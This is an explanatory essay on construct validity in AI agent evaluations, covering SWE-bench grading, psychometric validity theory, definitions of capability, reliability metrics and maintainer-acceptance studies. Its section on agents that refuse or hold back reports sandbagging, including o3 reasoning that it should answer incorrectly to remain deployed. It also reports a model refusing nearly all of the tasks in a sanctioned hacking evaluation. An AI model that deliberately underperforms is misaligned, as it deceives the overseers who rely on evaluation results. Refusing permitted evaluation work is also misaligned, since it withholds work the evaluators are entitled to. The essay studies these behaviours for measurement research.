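# Construct validity in agent capability evaluations: the target skill, the conditions for success and a fair testing environment

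## Agent evaluations and the question of construct validity

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system carries out a task in a computer environment, usually over many steps, and a grading procedure then determines whether it succeeded. The agent is a language model combined with software that lets it open files, run commands, browse the web or change a database. Developers run the agent on dozens or hundreds of tasks and usually publish one number, the share of tasks it passed. Readers interpret that score as a measure of a skill, such as fixing software or serving customers. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that interpretation. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, and researchers now apply it to AI benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading.

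### A bug report, a repository and hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) set the pattern for the best-known agent evaluations. Its tasks were built from problems that users had reported on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a made-up bug of this kind, in which a website's login lets in people who leave the password field empty.

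The agent receives the text of the bug report as its task instruction, along with the repository, the folder containing all the website's code, as it was before anyone fixed the bug. The model reads the report and proposes a first action, such as a search for every line that mentions passwords. The model only produces text, so the scaffold (the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model) runs the search and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop continues until the agent submits its change or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

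All of this happens inside an environment. Here it consists of the repository, a Python installation and the packages that the code needs; other evaluations add websites, databases or a second language model that plays a customer. The harness is the infrastructure that starts the environment, runs the agent, records its instructions, reasoning, actions and results in a log, and calls the grader at the end. (Anthropic's guide uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the harness.)

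The grader applies the agent's change to the code and runs tests that the agent has not seen. These tests are short programs that check what the code does. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of them. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the original programmers' fix is in place. For the login bug, such a test submits an empty password and checks that the login is refused. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, and they catch changes that break something else, such as by locking out users with correct passwords. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

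SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that OpenAI put together in 2024 with software engineers, who screened out flawed ones. OpenAI has since dropped it and explained why in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), but the general design is still in use. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) collected nine coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models at the time. Seven of the eight they could analyse report a pass rate on tasks.

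Anthropic points out that a score of this kind measures the model and the scaffold together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Such an upgrade can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

### Why agents are harder to test than question-answering models

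A multiple-choice question can be graded by comparing the chosen letter with an answer key. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why agent evaluations are less simple. The tasks need a working environment with tools, and the results are unstructured, such as free text, code or edited files.

The login bug, for example, has no single right answer. One programmer would reject empty passwords in the login form, another in the function that compares passwords, and a third might rewrite that function. *SWE-bench* allows solutions that differ from the original fix, which Jimenez and colleagues count as a strength. The grader therefore has to judge a change by its behaviour, and tests can try only a few of the inputs that a login might receive. If the hidden tests submit only an empty password and a missing one,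 a change that rejects both but still lets in someone who types three spaces gets a false pass. A false failure occurs when the agent repairs the login properly but words the error message differently from what a test expects.

The agent's own account of its work cannot replace such checks. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

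The length of agent runs causes further problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe runs that range from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. An early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that misjudges where the website checks passwords may spend the rest of its budget editing the wrong file, however well it edits. A single pass or fail at the end also discards nearly all of the information in the run. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project, and both get the same grade.

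The testing environment can also break in ways that a printed question cannot. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail simply because of the operating system or Python version. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

### What psychologists meant by construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify which qualities of a psychological test should be investigated before it is published. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained and extended the committee's main innovation, the idea of construct validity. They began with three older types of validity. Predictive validity is the correlation between the test and something measured later. Concurrent validity is the correlation between the test and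 something measured at about the same time. Content validity requires the test to sample systematically from a defined universe of items.

These suffice when somebody can observe the thing of interest directly, but often nobody can. A psychologist who wants to measure anxiety, for example, has no direct reading of it to compare the test with, and so has to treat it as a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

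In their worked example, scores on a hypothetical test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. A psychologist who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at such news. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. If X measured ambition, the pattern would be different, so the psychologist can fairly safely reject that interpretation.

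The same reasoning applies to the login bug. We can observe that an agent passes 70% of 500 tasks, but saying that it is good at software engineering explains that score with a construct. The agent may instead have remembered the published fixes from its training data or found the corrected code in the repository's history.

Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Messick concluded in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on test scores, rather than of the test itself. The same set of bug reports can therefore support one claim well and another badly. Messick also described two ways a test can go wrong. In "construct underrepresentation", the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the skill. In "construct-irrelevant variance", something unrelated to the skill raises or lowers the scores. For example, poor readers who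 know their history score too low on a history exam written in difficult prose, and people who have already seen the passage in a reading test score too high. Similarly, a missing software package can lower an agent's score, and a leaked solution can raise it. Messick conceded that people will disagree about what is unrelated to a skill, especially when the skill is complex and combines several abilities.

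In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a language-model benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. They reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences and found that 53.4% offered at least some evidence of construct validity. Their sample ends in 2024 and covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it provides little evidence about the newest agent evaluations.

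### What people decide on the strength of a score

Validity in Messick's sense extends to the actions based on scores, so it matters who acts on agent scores. According to Kirgis and colleagues, benchmark scores shape decisions about releasing, funding and deploying models. Anthropic advises companies to build their own evaluations, partly so that they can assess and adopt a new model in days instead of weeks. Governments use scores too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and so which developers carry heavier obligations.

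Safety research depends on the same inference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies of whether AI systems could escape human control, and construct validity is the first dimension of its scoring scheme. A study earns the best grade only if it defines precisely what it measures and addresses other explanations of its results, such as memorisation or instruction-following.

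Whether false passes or false failures do more harm depends on the decision the test informs. A company that buys a coding agent because of false passes gets bad code. In a test of whether an agent can break into computer networks, false failures are more dangerous because they make a capable model look harmless, and its developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

### Reliability, internal validity and external validity

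Reliability is how closely a measurement's results agree when it is repeated under the same conditions. An agent's results vary from run to run, so evaluators often have it attempt each task several times. An agent that fixes the login bug in 75% of its attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of fixing it three times in a row. Evaluators use pass^k to denote the estimated probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts.

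A measurement can be reliable and still be wrong. If the hidden tests never include a password made of spaces, they will pass the same defective change every time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) draws this distinction for graders of customer-service agents, where "success" can mean that the agent handled the request, that it kept to company policy, or that it was right to commit to an action such as a refund. A single grader may track these three very differently. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes failures in coding agents that recur consistently across repeated runs and give no outward sign of error. More repetitions would narrow the error bars around such results without making them more accurate. Evidence of validity has to come from comparing scores with other measures. Scores should agree with other measures of the same skill (convergent validity) and diverge from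 measures of different skills (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

Kirgis and colleagues also use two terms from the older literature on experiments. Internal validity is the extent to which scores reflect capability, so that high-scoring agents have the skill and low-scoring agents lack it. External validity is the extent to which that capability carries over to real-world use. For example, an agent might be good at fixing bugs in well-kept public Python projects and still be of little help with a bank's thirty-year-old private code.

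Researchers classify types of validity differently. Messick gathers every kind of evidence about the meaning of scores under construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity separate. Kirgis and colleagues treat construct validity as part of internal validity, and acknowledge that the boundary with external validity is fluid. Their example is a limit on how much text an agent may process. If the claim is that a benchmark measures a general capacity for cyberattacks, a limit that stops the agent too early undermines the score's internal validity. If the claim covers only this model with this scaffold and this budget, the score is accurate, and the doubt is about external validity, or how well the score applies to attackers with more money. The test is the same in both cases, so the type of validity in question depends on the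 claim, which is a good reason to settle the claim first.

### The three requirements

In an appendix on internal validity, Kirgis and colleagues state what the designer of a capability evaluation must have for its construct to be valid:

- **A clearly specified capability target.** Without one, nobody can say whether the tasks cover the skill or what a high score would be evidence of.
- **Necessary and sufficient conditions for success.** If passing is not sufficient, agents that left the bug in place get credit; if it is not necessary, agents that fixed the bug are marked as failures.
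- **A stable testing environment that is "fair" to the agent on a common-sense interpretation of the task.** Otherwise a crashed server, a missing package or an answer left lying around decides the grade.

Zhu and colleagues set a similar standard. An agent should complete the task if and only if it has the target skill, and it should get a positive grade if and only if it completes the task. Kirgis and colleagues add that an evaluator can seldom confirm any of this from the scores alone and has to read the logs.

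Current practice often falls short of the first requirement. Berndt and colleagues found an explicit statement of the skill under test for only two of the eight coding benchmarks they analysed, and had to infer it from the tasks for the other six. They note that this does not prove any of the benchmarks invalid, but it leaves no clear basis for judging the other two requirements. Whether the hidden tests are sufficient for "fixing the login" depends on whether the skill includes thinking of passwords made of spaces, which the bug report never mentioned. Whether it is fair to cut the agent off from the internet depends on whether looking things up is part of the job.

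## What it means to say that an agent has a skill

An evaluator who says that an agent can fix software bugs is making a claim that covers bugs it hasn't been given yet. The log shows only what the agent did on the bugs in the test. Inferring the broader claim from the log requires some idea of what a capability is. Philosophers have debated what it means for a person to be able to do something since at least 1910, because people can do many things that they are not doing at the moment. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* adapts one of the older proposals from that debate to language models. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried.

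### Succeeding if it tries

Harding and Sharadin lead up to their definition with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so he has to succeed over a range of vases. If he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability, so the tester should try better conditions. Even a perfect record doesn't prove that he has the ability, because he may have seen every vase before, with its label, or he may be picking out the shabbiest vases in a collection where the forgeries happen to be shabby. In both cases he gets the right answers by doing something other than detecting forgeries.

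A model can do X if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across a range of X tasks when it tries to do X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. "Trying" means only that aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output. It does not imply that the model has a will or intentions.

Harding and Sharadin offer a practical test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model would still output 57 if the user replaced 23 with 24, so it was not adding.

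The same idea works for the login bug. If the tester renames the files and rewords the bug report, a capable agent should still produce a working fix. If the tester also asks for the website to refuse passwords shorter than eight characters, the fix should change accordingly. An agent reciting a fix from its training data would probably get this second version wrong. Harding and Sharadin admit that such tests cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that it is unclear how much rewording it takes to be sure that a model is not relying on memory.

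Whether an agent has a skill also depends on the range of tasks. Kevin could do his job at an auction house where he only ever meets vases he has seen before, and Harding and Sharadin would say he has the ability in that setting, though not in general. Similarly, an agent that only remembers published fixes can fix bugs as long as each bug's fix has already been published. Few buyers want such an agent, so the evaluator has to state which bugs the claim covers.

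### Agents that refuse or hold back

The condition about trying matters most when an agent does not try. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, analysed 6,390 logs of agents built on nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each agent had ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles, which required finding a hidden string of text called the flag.

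About 30% of the logs from one model, which the institute calls B4, ran to roughly 800 messages. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it typically entered through the flag submission tool. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these runs from runs in which the model tried and failed. The institute concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted.

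Harding and Sharadin would have the tester compute the success rate only over runs in which the model tried. They warn that the result is weaker evidence when the model tried only a narrow range of tasks. Suppose an agent refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 70. Its success rate is 42% over all tasks and 60% over those it tried. The refused tasks may be harder than the others, so the 60% may not apply to them. If the agent had tried all 100 tasks, it could have solved between 42 and 72. A company considering buying the agent should look at the 42%, since a refusal leaves the work undone. A government worried about misuse should consider the upper limit of 72%, because somebody may find a prompt that gets past the refusals.

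Other cases are less clear than B4. Models A1, B2 and B3 started some tasks but later stopped engaging, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. The UK AI Security Institute calls these soft refusals. A person who abandons a hard puzzle after an hour has normally failed at it, and persistence is arguably part of the skill. But the institute thought that different prompts might get some of these models to use their tools more, in which case the set-up partly caused the failures. There is no obviously correct way to count such runs, so evaluators should decide how to count them before seeing the results.

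An agent can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Schoen and colleagues (2025), as reported by Kirgis and colleagues, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes underperformed on science questions to remain in deployment. In one log, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, it considered underperforming and then answered honestly.

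*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, so the experiment is better evidence that models can deliberately underperform than that they often do so in ordinary tests.

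On the conditional account, a sandbagging model still has the ability, because it was not trying to answer correctly. Sandbagging is hard to detect, however. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a method that neuropsychologists use to detect people who do badly on purpose. On a test with two options per question, somebody who knows nothing gets about half of the answers right. Somebody who gets far fewer right must know the correct answers in order to avoid them. But according to the paper's subtitle, small language models prompted to underperform favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. The method also cannot be used in most agent evaluations, because an agent that edited code at random would already score close to zero, and a sandbagging agent could not do noticeably worse.

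Harding and Sharadin's test would miss some sandbagging too. A model that always gave the correct sum plus one would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording changed, so it would count as trying to add and failing. To catch this, an evaluator would have to spot the pattern in the errors or read the model's reasoning. Harding and Sharadin say that their test is only one way to find the best explanation of an output, and that researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

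A model that never tries to do something is a problem for the definition itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin think this mostly makes models less likely to try, without removing the ability, since clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But if the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever get the model to write hate speech, most people would say that the model could no longer do it, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One repair is to require that some action open to the model would lead to success, and to count an action as more open the more likely the model is to take it. For existing models, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how much retraining it takes to bring a behaviour out, which would at least show how well hidden an ability is.

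### One success in a hundred

Suppose an agent fixes the login bug once in a hundred attempts. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every piece of text at random. It could also write a correct fix, but the chance is so small that nobody would ever see it happen. One success in a hundred is therefore evidence that the agent has some relevant ability, although we would not normally say that a programmer with this record can fix bugs.

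How reliably an agent must succeed to count as having a skill depends on the purpose of the claim. For harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin point out that even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. The UK AI Security Institute reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. On this measure, an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting credit for a task, and would have about a 63% chance with a hundred attempts. The measure makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can often try again and can usually see whether the attack worked. It makes less sense for fixing a website's login, because the owner may be unable to tell a correct fix from a plausible wrong one and would have to pay somebody to check all hundred.

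An average pass rate also combines reliability across tasks with reliability across repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that passes 70% of its attempts may fix 70% of the bugs every time and never fix the others, or it may fix each bug in 70% of its attempts. Its chance of fixing a randomly chosen bug three times in a row is 70% in the first case and 0.7³, or about 34%, in the second. The definition above requires success across a range of tasks, but anyone who needs the agent to fix a particular bug also needs to know how often it succeeds in repeated attempts at that bug.

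### Which system has the skill

Suppose the same model fixes 50% of the bugs with a scaffold that only lets it edit files, and 65% with one that also lets it run the code. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the trained network and count the scaffold among the background conditions. Their definition requires success in only one set of conditions, so the model has the ability it shows with the better scaffold, and the 50% reflects the limits of the other scaffold. For the same reason, they argue that a fair comparison of two models should test each in the conditions where it works best, even if this means using different prompts.

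They would treat some scaffolds differently. If a feature stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and an especially complex scaffold may effectively create a new model. For example, a scaffold might have the model write five fixes, run the project's tests on each and submit the best one. A company that buys this agent gets the model and scaffold together and has little reason to care which of them produced the fix. The 50% and the 65% are then both correct because they are scores of two different agents.

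The text limit that Kirgis and colleagues use as an example raises the same issue. Each attempt in the UK institute's hacking tests could use at most 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. The scores are accurate for these models with this scaffold and budget, but they may understate the models' general ability to hack. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which hacking performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens. A success within the limit is evidence that a model can hack both under these conditions and in general, but a failure may be only weak evidence that it lacks the general ability.

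### Three accounts of what a test measures

The conditional account explains what it is to have a skill, but a tester also needs to know what connects the skill to a score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three philosophical accounts of this connection.

Borsboom defends a causal account, in which a test measures a skill if the skill exists and differences in the skill cause differences in the scores. For a test of bug-fixing to meet this standard, there would have to be something inside the agents that makes them pass, and better agents would have to have more of it. Freiesleben finds this account hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mainly found mechanisms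 for narrow behaviours, such as addition or knowledge about a particular city.

On the inferential account, which Messick developed and Kane later refined, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores, not on whether the skill exists. A company would have to defend each step from "this agent passed 70% of the tasks" to "this agent will save our programmers time". Freiesleben objects that this account makes validity extremely broad, since it also covers the ethical consequences of using a test, and that it gives little help with defining the skill.

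Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable things. For example, a test for anxiety should correlate with sweaty palms but not with social class. Researchers can use such a network without deciding whether the skill exists inside the model, and they have to spell out what they mean in order to draw it up.

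Evaluators would first draw the network, then build tests for the narrow tasks in it, combine the results into a score for the capability, and check whether the scores of many models correlate as expected. Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example, drawing on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In people, reasoning correlates with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Some studies suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are bad, or reasoning in language models is not connected to memory in the way it is in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature, but concedes that there is no straightforward way to settle such conflicts and that a theory of human abilities may need changes before it fits language models.

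Borsboom's more damaging objection is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Imagine that models trained on more code are better programmers and also remember more published bug fixes. A bug-fixing test that models passed entirely from memory would still correlate strongly with other programming tests. Freiesleben replies that if a real skill causes the scores, the expected correlations have to appear, so their absence is evidence against the test's validity. If no real skill causes the scores, the correlations still give some justification for describing models with words such as "reasoning".

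That reply does not help with the memory example, where the correlations are present but the score is still misleading. An experiment would help. The tester could give the agents bugs that users reported after the models' training data ended, or altered versions of old bugs, and see whether the scores fall. This would provide the evidence Borsboom wants about what causes the passes, without requiring anyone to locate a "bug-fixing skill" inside the model. Freiesleben mentions a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary. This seems more useful for agent evaluations than picking one, because a network can clarify what the skill is but cannot show how an agent got its passes.

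### How benchmark authors define what they measure

Many benchmark authors do not give a widely accepted definition of what they are measuring, let alone draw a network. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles, 29 experts found that 78.2% of the articles gave a definition, but that 47.8% of these definitions were contested, either because many definitions are possible or because no clear one exists. Only about 41% of all the articles therefore gave a widely accepted definition. The review's figure of 53.4% for articles with some evidence of validity is generous, since it includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

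Another problem is that 61.2% of the articles described what they measured as a combination of several abilities. In one, "agentic capabilities" included recognising what the user wants and producing structured output. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately, because a low combined score does not show which one is missing.

These percentages depend on difficult judgements. Second reviewers independently checked 46 of the articles, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also predates the newest agent evaluations, but Berndt and colleagues' findings on recent coding benchmarks suggest that the problem persists.

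### A specification for the bug-fixing test

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to define the skill precisely, state what the definition covers and leaves out, and list any components. They add that it can help to say what the skill is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The table applies this advice and the conditional account to an invented evaluation with bugs like the login bug. The numbers are illustrative.

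| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Skill | Given a user's bug report and the project's code, find the cause of the fault and change the code so that the fault no longer occurs and everything else still works. |
| Scope | Faults in Python web applications that users reported after the model's training data ended, and that a programmer who knows the project could repair within four hours. The repair must also cover inputs that trigger the same fault but do not appear in the report. |
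| Exclusions | Recalling or looking up a published fix, adding new features, working in other programming languages, writing code that is easy to read. |
| Permitted resources | The repository as it was when the user reported the bug, without its later history; a working Python installation with the project's packages and existing tests; an offline copy of the packages' documentation; no internet access; 5 million tokens per attempt. |
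| Attempts | A refusal is not an attempt, and the evaluator reports refusals separately. An agent that starts work and gives up has failed. The evaluator makes no claim about a bug with fewer than three attempts. |
| Required reliability | A pass^3 of at least 0.8 on 200 bugs, with five runs per bug. |
| System covered | One dated version of the model, with one version of the scaffold and fixed settings. |

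This scope covers passwords made only of spaces, so the hidden tests have to include one. An agent fails if its repair still accepts that password. Another evaluator could reasonably limit the skill to the inputs that the bug report mentions. The same repair would then pass, but the score would support a narrower claim about what the agent can do.

The ban on internet access is less realistic, since most programmers look things up all the time, but it prevents the agent from finding the original programmers' fix, which may be online. An evaluator who mainly wanted to predict how useful the agent would be at work might allow web searches and block only the pages that contain the fix.

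The reliability requirement is stricter than it may look. Kirgis and colleagues give the standard formula for pass^k. For each bug, it divides the number of ways to choose k successful attempts by the number of ways to choose any k attempts, then averages the results over all bugs. With five attempts and k = 3, a bug that the agent fixes every time contributes 1, one that it fixes four times contributes 4/10, and one that it fixes three times contributes 1/10. An agent equally good at every bug would have to succeed in about 93% of its attempts to reach 0.8.

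If the agent falls short of 0.8, the evaluator can conclude that this agent does not reliably fix bugs of this kind with these resources. To argue that the model itself cannot fix them, the evaluator would have to try other prompts, better scaffolds and larger budgets, and check the logs for refusals and sandbagging. Even then, the model might be able to fix such bugs under conditions that nobody has tried.

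## Whether the tasks test the named skill

Even if every correct repair passed the hidden tests for the login bug and every defective one failed, the score could still mislead people, because the tasks may not match the skill that the evaluators name. The tasks might leave out part of the skill, as a test of "web development" would if it contained only login bugs. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation. The tasks might also demand something unrelated to the skill, which causes what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, if all the bug reports were in Finnish, an agent that repairs logins well but reads Finnish badly would fail.

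An extraneous demand usually lowers scores, especially for agents that are bad at meeting it, so it can change which agent scores highest. The effect of a missing demand depends on how good the agent is at what the tasks leave out. A test made up of login bugs overrates an agent that is excellent at logins and poor at page layout, and underrates one with the opposite strengths.

### One capability at a time

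*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, is written for people who want to add an evaluation to the UK AI Security Institute's collection. It recommends that an evaluation measure one capability robustly. It also advises developers to avoid extraneous components that could make a model look less capable than it is, such as an overly strict answer format. The institute does not make these recommendations a condition of acceptance.

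Whether a demand is extraneous can depend on the claim being tested. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.5 had to repaginate a 42-page document, fix captions that had become separated from their figures, and list the fixes in a prescribed format. The model laid out the pages correctly and found all five captions, but it listed only page numbers where the format also required an identifier for each caption. It scored 0.70, below the pass mark of 0.8. The format is extraneous if the claim is about page layout, but it is part of the skill if the claim is that the agent can pass its results to another program, which might crash on a badly formed list.

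A more general objection to the rule is that real work mixes skills, and some failures occur only when skills are combined. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent edited a document by typing commands, then looked at it in a word processor that still showed the old version. The agent concluded that the edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote its own correct work. Separate tests of typing commands and reading the screen would have missed this failure.

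Black and colleagues suggest splitting a long evaluation into subtasks for its main steps while keeping one task that covers the whole process. Suppose one agent finds the fault in 90% of cases, repairs it in 90% and reports it in the right format in 60%, while another agent's rates are 70%, 70% and 100%. If the steps are independent, both agents complete about 49% of the full tasks, and only the subtask results show that they need different improvements. Realistic tasks can still follow the rule of testing "one capability" if that can mean a combination of skills, provided that the evaluators name the combination and the tasks demand nothing outside it.

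### What coding tasks leave out

The "SWE" in SWE-bench stands for software engineering. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features and 4% are refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The engineers who screened the tasks estimated that somebody familiar with the code could do 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Only three of the 500 tasks would take more than four hours. Engineers who attempted four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so the estimates may be too low, but four tasks are too few to correct the rest.

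The code is not very varied either. All the tasks come from twelve Python projects, and nearly half come from one, the web framework Django. Half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier.

Much of this narrowness is a side effect of making the tasks gradable. The benchmark's creators needed changes that came with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and the engineers then removed reports that were too vague. Both steps made grading fairer, but they also left out a large part of a programmer's job, which is working out what somebody wants from an unclear request.

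Researchers disagree about bug reports that already suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues, whom Brand and Denain cite, call this "solution leak" and think it makes the benchmark unrealistic and too easy. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often suggest fixes and that many projects ask for them. They are right that such tasks are realistic, but if the target skill includes finding the cause of a fault, a task whose report names the cause does not test that part of the skill.

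The benchmark also has extraneous demands. Brand and Denain found that some models failed tasks because they often could not call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold correctly. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with those tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Following the conventions of one set of tools is a separate skill, and it may not matter to a buyer who uses another scaffold.

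Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score on the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and some of its tests reject correct work. Even if every test were sound, the tasks would still cover only this narrow range of work.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes go into it, may reject a fix that works. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues and said whether they would merge each one into the project. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5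 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR included 47 of the original human patches as a control, without telling the maintainers who had written each patch. The projects had accepted all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

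The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they did not solve the problem, others because they broke other code, and others because they were of poor quality, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the complaints about quality suggest that the tasks leave out a requirement. A patch that leaves the problem in place or breaks something else is a false pass on almost any definition of bug-fixing, so the tests are at fault. Whether a clumsy patch that works should count as a success depends on the claim being made about the agent's skill. The specification in the previous section excludes writing code that is easy to read, so an agent could meet it and still produce patches that the maintainers reject. A company that plans to merge the agent's code with little editing needs a specification that includes quality.

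METR repeated the comparison with a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models again scored about half as high as they did on the automatic tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR also checked whether the tests had rejected patches that maintainers would have accepted, and found this for only one of 27 issues.

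The comparison was not entirely fair to the agents, which had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use, and some may have recognised the human patches. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better. METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing, because the result changed with the choice of models.

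Forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on the choice of grader. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes if success means passing the automatic tests, and about 8 minutes if it means approval by the maintainers.

### Computer use without looking at the screen

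OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer jobs, such as editing slides or changing browser settings, on a virtual computer running Ubuntu Linux. The grader checks only the final state of the computer. Many people would take a high score as evidence that the agent can use a graphical interface.

Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks and found that about 15% require only a terminal, a window in which users type commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, one of these tasks is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a few lines of code can do once the agent knows which file is open. One researcher classified every task, a colleague checked a random sample, and the percentages are based on how often the two agreed.

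Li and colleagues tested an agent on OSWorld that could only type commands and could not see the screen. It completed 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for an agent with the same model that could see the screen, and needed about half as many steps. The agent that could see the screen did better in LibreOffice's word processor, scoring 87.0% to the other's 78.3%. In the image editor GIMP, where one would expect sight to matter most, the agent without a screen did better, by 57.7% to 42.3%. Li and colleagues had their own benchmark to promote, but their results suggest that OSWorld, if anything, depends on the graphical interface even less than Epoch AI's figures indicate.

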